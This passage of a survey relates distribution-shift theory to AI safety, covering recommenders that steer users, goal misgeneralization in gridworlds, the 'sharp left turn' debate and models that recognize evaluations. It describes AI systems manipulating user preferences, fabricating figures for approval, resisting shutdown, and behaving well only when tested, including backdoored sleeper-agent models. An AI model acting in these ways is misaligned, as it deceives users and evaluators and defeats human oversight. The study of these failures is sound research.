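Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the user base and the users' interests faster, and changed interests more overall. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues had built these feedback effects into the simulation, so it shows only that a change of training method can amplify them, not how strong they are on real sites. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60%, and caused less below that level.

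Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices its current score to improve its surroundings, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. The researchers think this is because the copies of the site become less alike as their users change, so a network that suits one audience may not suit the next. This is a serious limitation because real audiences also differ.

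### From the stable point to the optimal one

The two lines of work describe the same step in different words. The video site has an incentive to promote at level 2, but ordinary retraining hides it because each round treats the audience's interest as fixed. Suppose many copies of the site, each with its own audience, used different levels of promotion, and an outer process copied those with the lowest loss after their audiences had responded. A site at level 2 would have a lower loss than one at 4/3, so the outer process would reveal the incentive and move the population from the stable point toward the optimal one.

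Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) take this step deliberately in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Because stable models can be far from optimal, they develop algorithms that minimize performative risk directly. They see ignoring the model's influence as a missed opportunity to improve performance, whereas Krueger and colleagues see it as a possible safeguard. The mathematics doesn't favor either view, since a lower performative risk is desirable only if the designers approve of how the system achieved it.

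An optimal model may be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. In a version with numbers chosen for convenience, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

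Safety researchers have studied this problem for oracle AI, a system that only answers questions about the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses Perdomo and colleagues' terms. A strictly proper scoring rule normally gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs. The paper counts a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made the report. Performatively stable reports are always honest in this sense, but the paper proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the performatively optimal report is dishonest, even when exactly one honest report exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explores zero-sum competition between forecasters as a solution.

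This fits the older formalism better than it fits goal misgeneralization. A recommender that steers its users scores well on the metric it was trained on, so Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem, a gap between what the designers measured and what they intended.

### Citations and later work

Neither 2020 paper cites the other. None of the 42 references in Perdomo and colleagues' paper is by Krueger, while Krueger and colleagues cite the 2009 book on dataset shift and Moreno-Torres's review. Krueger, Maharaj and other safety researchers had already presented their idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, where they objected to the assumption that a learning system doesn't influence its data. The two groups therefore seem to have reached the subject independently, and the usual complaint that safety researchers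 renamed an existing theory doesn't hold on this topic.

The separation continued in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, which doesn't cite Krueger either, even though its distinction between learning and steering is nearly the one Krueger and colleagues drew. The survey does cite a 2024 paper on reward hacking in language models by Alexander Pan, Jacob Steinhardt and others, so the newer safety literature has begun to reach the field. Performative prediction has also faced the charge that it renames an older idea. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, denies that the field is "merely a re-packaging" of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

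Much of the recent theory extends the results on stability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes, then examines whether such forecasts are worth having. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability result that holds for any distribution map, without the limit on sensitivity. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the quantity that determines whether retraining converges also determines whether a model can give valid guarantees about its own uncertainty. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine shift that the model causes with shift from outside, since real data usually contain both. In the video example, tastes might drift independently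 while promotion also changed them, so the stable point would move over time.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the stability results to language models that train on text generated by earlier models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) is about users of language models, who change their prompts to get better answers and rely on a model less after seeing it make mistakes. The model therefore changes which tasks people bring to it, and a fixed benchmark can't detect this change.

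Other researchers have tried to limit the steering itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to change users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. They use past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change its users, and penalize changes outside a range considered safe, which could be based on how users would have changed without the system's interference. The predictions were effective in simulations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a period. Both approaches need someone to decide which changes are acceptable, and the theory of distribution shift can't provide that judgment.

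### An agent that exposes its own wrong goal

Unlike the recommender, which benefits from changing its data, the agent in Monster Gridworld, an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, does worse because it changes its own. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point for running into a monster unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points.

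The main agents trained on episodes of 25 steps. Monsters almost always survive that long, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. In the 200-step test episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the 100-step agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

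In Monster Gridworld, the starting grids came from the same distribution in training and in the test, and only the length of the episode changed. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, so a critic could treat a whole level as the input and describe the change as ordinary covariate shift between two fixed distributions. Treating the starting grid as the input in Monster Gridworld leaves no shift to describe. The shift appears only when the inputs are the individual states the agent visits, and those depend on the agent. An agent too clumsy to destroy the monsters would never have reached a grid without them, and its tendency to collect shields would have continued to look correct.

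Performative prediction can describe this. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of their framework, where θ is the policy and D(θ) is the distribution of states and actions it leads to. In these terms, importance weighting is awkward because the weights depend on q, and q depends on which agent training produces. The convergence theorem helps little here, because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack, and because it concerns repeated retraining, whereas these agents had stopped learning before the test.

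Krueger and colleagues' remedy wouldn't have helped either, because there was no hidden incentive to remove. The agent destroyed monsters because they reduced its score. Emptying the grid was a side effect, and the agent then earned less reward than a better-trained agent. Managing incentives helps when a system gains from changing its data, but this agent needed training episodes long enough to include the period after it had destroyed the monsters.

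A second experiment in the same paper, Tree Gridworld, keeps the agent learning throughout. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement raised its score. Its growing skill then caused the distribution shift. It cleared most of its grids and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing.

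The original distribution map assumes that using the same model again always produces the same data. That assumption fails here because a careful policy gets steady reward in a forest but close to nothing on ground that earlier policies cleared. Researchers have since extended performative prediction to settings with this kind of memory. Retraining can still come too late. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and later learning could not bring them back.

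## Distribution shift from a system's own growing capabilities

The agent in Tree Gridworld destroyed its forest as it got better at chopping trees. Safety researchers worry about this kind of shift more than about changes like the moved coin in CoinRun, because developers keep making their systems more capable, and a weak system's good behavior may be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. Greater capability can change behavior in several ways, and the theory of distribution shift fits some of them much better than others.

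| What happens | What changes | How the older theory fits |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable agent reaches new states | The distribution of states, because it depends on the agent's policy | Covariate shift, but with little or no training data for the new states |
| A more capable model responds differently to the same inputs | The model | There is no dataset shift |
| A model can distinguish tests from real use | A cue that is irrelevant to the task | Covariate shift, but the model may have a reason to look for the cue |

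### How the agent destroyed its forest

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues put the agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and never reset it. With n trees standing, from one to nine, the chance of a new tree at each step is

r(n) = 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log(11)

This never exceeds about 0.29, so no agent can average more than 0.29 points a step for long.

A simplified calculation shows why extra skill suddenly stops helping the agent. Suppose the agent chops c trees per step, however many are standing. At c = 0.05, regrowth outpaces chopping even with one tree left, so the forest stays nearly full. At c = 0.2, the forest tends to recover if five trees are left but to shrink if three are left. At c = 0.35, chopping outpaces regrowth whatever the size of the forest, and the trees disappear. The agent's reward therefore rises with its speed for a while and then drops almost to zero.

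Since the agent never stops learning, Shah and colleagues count everything it has experienced so far as training data and the present moment as the test. If d_k is the distribution of grids the agent encounters at stage k, the comparison is between

p = the average of d₁, …, d_{t−1} and q = d_t

The reward and the regrowth rule never change, so the best action in any given grid stays the same. This is therefore covariate shift in which the distribution q depends on the policy, as performative prediction allows. But early in training nearly every grid has ten trees, so the importance weight for a grid with two trees would be enormous or undefined.

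The researchers also measured how the agent itself had changed. They took versions of it from different stages of training and tested each with a fixed number of trees, replacing every felled tree immediately. They then calculated the agent's "affinity" for trees:

affinity = (agent's reward − random agent's reward) / (greedy agent's reward − random agent's reward)

If a random agent earned 10 points and a greedy one 50, an agent with 30 would have an affinity of 0.5.

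| Stage of training | Affinity for trees | State of the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Near zero | Usually ten trees |
| Just after the first peak in reward | Clearly positive, even with one to three trees left | Most grids lose every tree |
| Recovery | Near zero with one to three trees left | Trees return |
| End | Near zero with up to six trees, much higher from seven | Usually six to nine trees |

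Each test holds the number of trees constant, so the changes in affinity come from the agent. The test isn't perfect, because it places trees at random, whereas in the real run the surviving trees tend to be far from the agent.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's experience up to the first peak fitted a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. A critic can reply that the agent had hardly ever encountered a thin forest and may not have learned that thin forests regrow slowly, which would be ignorance rather than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a little tuning could teach the agent the intended task. This agent took a long time to recover, but bare ground provides almost no reward to learn from, so the slow recovery doesn't settle whether the agent meets the definition.

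Designers could have foreseen this collapse by running the greedy agent that the researchers used to calculate affinity. This check works only while someone can write a program that performs the task better than the learner will.

### The same inputs and a more capable model

Now suppose that a model improves but its inputs still come from the same distribution p. There is no dataset shift, and the average loss changes by

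Δ = average over p of [ℓ(f_new(x), y) − ℓ(f_old(x), y)]

When engineers train a new model, they can measure this shift by repeating their old tests on it. But a system can also become more capable after testing. It might accumulate knowledge in a memory, or learn a much faster way to reason from an explanation in its input. Its weights would be the same, but the earlier test results would no longer describe it.

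More capability can change what a system does even if its goal stays the same, because it has more options to choose from. In the following invented example, an assistant writes reports and picks whichever option will get the most approval:

| Option | Approval | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty report | 4 | 4 |
| Careful report | 7 | 7 |
| Report with convincing false figures | 9 | 1 |

An assistant that can't yet invent convincing figures writes the careful report. Once it can invent them, usefulness falls from 7 to 1, although the request and the assistant's goal haven't changed.

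This is goal misgeneralization if the designers reward usefulness and the assistant came to seek approval because the two had always gone together. Further training should then discourage the false figures, much as the tree-chopping agent eventually learned to limit its chopping. If the designers reward approval instead, the reward itself is wrong, and further training makes false figures more common.

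In 2022, Alexander Pan and others studied agents trained on misspecified rewards. They varied the size of the model, how finely the agent could control its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively past a capability threshold, and its true reward fell sharply. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites this work as evidence that specifying rewards correctly will get harder as systems become more capable.

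These results show that a trend among weaker agents can be a bad guide to stronger ones, but they aren't examples of goal misgeneralization, since the reward was wrong from the start. The simplified forest calculation has a similar threshold with a correct reward. Pan's team proposed treating the detection of such agents as an anomaly detection problem, in which the aim is to find unusual policies rather than the unusual inputs that distribution-shift researchers usually look for.

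A critic can still describe the upgrade as dataset shift by adding the model's level of capability, c, to the input. Training then covers pairs (x, c) with low values of c, and later use involves higher ones, so this is covariate shift without overlap. The description is valid, but it provides no data about high values of c. Developers would have to extrapolate from weaker models, and sudden thresholds make that extrapolation unreliable.

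### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Nate Soares makes a much stronger prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that an AI system will at some point become competent far outside its training distribution, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that the good behavior its developers trained into it will not carry over. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

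The argument depends on a difference between skills and goals. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because these lessons share a simple logical structure, just as every problem about sharing apples follows the same laws of arithmetic. A system that starts to learn these lessons is therefore likely to learn more of them. Soares sees no comparable reason for it to adopt the goals its developers want, since accurate thinking serves almost any goal. A capable system may also discover that restrictions, such as allowing people to shut it down, interfere with its goals.

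Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games to let certain characters remove it from play. The training works in every game, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Later the system's skills improve well beyond the games, and it starts trying to avoid being shut down.

The main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favored genetic fitness, but it produced people who like food and sex for their own sake. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

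Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that ancestral and modern humans are more like two systems trained separately on different data than like one system trained in one environment and used in another, because people learn throughout their lives. Distribution shift means running f_A, a model trained in environment A, in environment B. According to Pope, the human case instead compares f_A with f_B, a fresh model trained in B. Differences between those two models are weak evidence of how either would behave outside its own training.

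Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, but before culture, almost all that learning was lost when the animal died. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, knowledge would accumulate roughly 100,000 times faster than through genetic evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing power into a single large training run, so Pope thinks they can't get a similar jump by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost.

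In the reply, Pope considers rapid progress possible if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data, but expects most alignment techniques to keep working. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimizers, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. This is reasonable evidence about gradual improvements, but weaker evidence against Soares, who predicts failure only once a system is far more capable than those Pope had in mind.

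Other safety researchers have divided the prediction into separate claims that capabilities will generalize to many domains, that existing alignment techniques will then fail, and that people won't be able to intervene in time. Their version doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, though one could happen if a single missing skill holds back many others. For example, a plan that needs five skills will succeed less than 2% of the time if four of them work 95% of the time and the fifth works 2% of the time. Raising the fifth to 90% raises the plan's success rate to about 73%.

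A commenter on Soares's essay accepted that accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals might each have a simple structure, but asked why AI systems wouldn't learn to do science well before they learned to resist being shut down. Some writers even hold that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, tries to reconcile the two positions, partly by comparing how much autonomy and supervision each side assumes the AI has. Its conclusions are mostly pessimistic.

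Theorems about dataset shift don't show which of these views is correct. The error bound from domain adaptation can be small for a skill and useless for a goal in the same system, as in CoinRun, but it gives no reason to expect this in every system. Soares offers a reason but supports it mostly by analogy. Soares also admits that skeptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late, because most of the warning Soares expects has already arrived.

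### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

Soares has separately objected to the term "misgeneralization" because it covers two different failures. Suppose developers train an AI to make people happy. The AI might learn a slightly wrong concept of happiness that matches the developers' until it is powerful enough to reach extreme cases, such as keeping everyone on drugs. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all, but instead had a mixture of drives that happened to balance out in training until new abilities upset the balance.

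Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" is misleading in both cases, but more so for the mixture of drives. A primate that gets smarter and invents condoms hasn't misgeneralized its concept of genetic fitness, because it never had one. Pope's objection to the evolutionary analogy applies here too, but the distinction makes sense without the analogy.

The wrong concept of happiness is easy to describe in older terms as underspecification combined with a distribution that depends on the policy. The wrong concept agrees with the right one on every training input but differs on inputs that only a powerful system could bring about. The mixture of drives is closer to the example of the invented assistant, whose preferences stayed the same while its options grew. The mixture also fits Langosco and colleagues' definition less well, because there may be no simple reward that the agent appears to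 optimize.

In the discussion that followed, one person defended the word as ordinary usage. Programmers say their software did the wrong thing when it did something they hadn't intended, and nobody takes this to imply a natural standard of correctness. Another suggested "malgeneralization", which implies only a bad result. A third argued that an AI that drugs people into happiness is doing well on its training objective, so the specification is at fault.

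Soares worries that people will expect the whole problem to disappear as AI systems get smarter. A smarter system will understand what its developers mean by happiness, but that doesn't make it pursue what they mean. The theorem about robust agents supports this, since an accurate causal model is compatible with any goal.

### Tests that a model can recognize

More capable models may also be better at recognizing when someone is testing them. Divide each input into the task t and a cue e, such as an artificial-looking prompt, that distinguishes tests from real use. The correct output depends only on the task:

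p(y | t, e) = p(y | t)

If only e changes between testing and real use, the change is an apparently harmless covariate shift. A model that ignores e will behave the same way in both settings, but one that responds to e can pass every test and do anything after that. Reweighting the test results doesn't help, because no test includes the value e takes in real use.

A deceptively aligned model has a reason to look for differences between training and test data, and Ngo and colleagues compare it to an employee who works harder when the manager is present. They acknowledge that such a large change in behavior seems strange to anyone used to assuming that both sets of data come from one distribution. Older research mostly deals with cues that a model picks up by accident. But if a model is looking for cues, removing one may only lead it to use another.

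Planning isn't necessary for this kind of behavior. Ngo and colleagues cite digital organisms that evolved to recognize an evaluation, stopped their unwanted behavior during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well during training and badly when the date indicated deployment. The bad behavior often persisted through safety training in the largest models. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that the behavior can persist, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

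Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been in its pretraining data, and it was right every time. Even without explicit dates, GPT-4 could use clues such as a person having changed jobs. This showed that it could recognize text from outside its pretraining data, but not that it could recognize a safety test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six models. In every model, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Domain adaptation researchers use similar classifiers to estimate how much two domains differ.

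An AUROC of 0.7 would not let a model hide very effectively. Suppose the probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, and a model misbehaves only when the score makes deployment seem likely enough. If it accepts a 1% chance of misbehaving in any given test, it can misbehave in only about 6% of real uses. With an AUROC of 0.99, it could misbehave in about 83% at the same risk. This calculation also assumes that the model acts on the information the probe detects, which a successful probe doesn't show.

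It isn't clear that models get steadily better at recognizing evaluations as they get larger. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared 11 models from three families and found no smooth trend that held across the families. In two families, the layer where a probe worked best was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. The internal signal was also consistently stronger than what the models showed in their behavior.

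Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that their smaller models relied on the prompt's format to recognize evaluations, while the larger ones often reasoned about the context. That would make recognition harder to prevent, since evaluators can change a prompt's format more easily than they can make an invented situation convincing.

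A model's ability to recognize tests also affects how developers interpret the results. In September 2026, a revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that test results should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The revision also used the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Recognizing a test isn't misbehavior, and a model may act the same way whether or not it recognizes one, but as a model gets better at recognizing tests, evaluators can conclude less from a test that finds no failures.

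One remedy from domain adaptation is to make the network represent both settings in the same way. In CoinRun this would have removed information the agent needed, but a cue that only identifies tests is irrelevant to the task, so in principle removing it should not hurt performance. Singh and Chaudhary tried something similar by rewriting prompts to remove signs of a test and adjusting the network's internal activity to counteract its representation of being evaluated. On 200 prompts that had produced strong evaluation awareness, the combination changed the models' behavior about 71% of the time on average, more than either method alone, but they tested it only on compact models.
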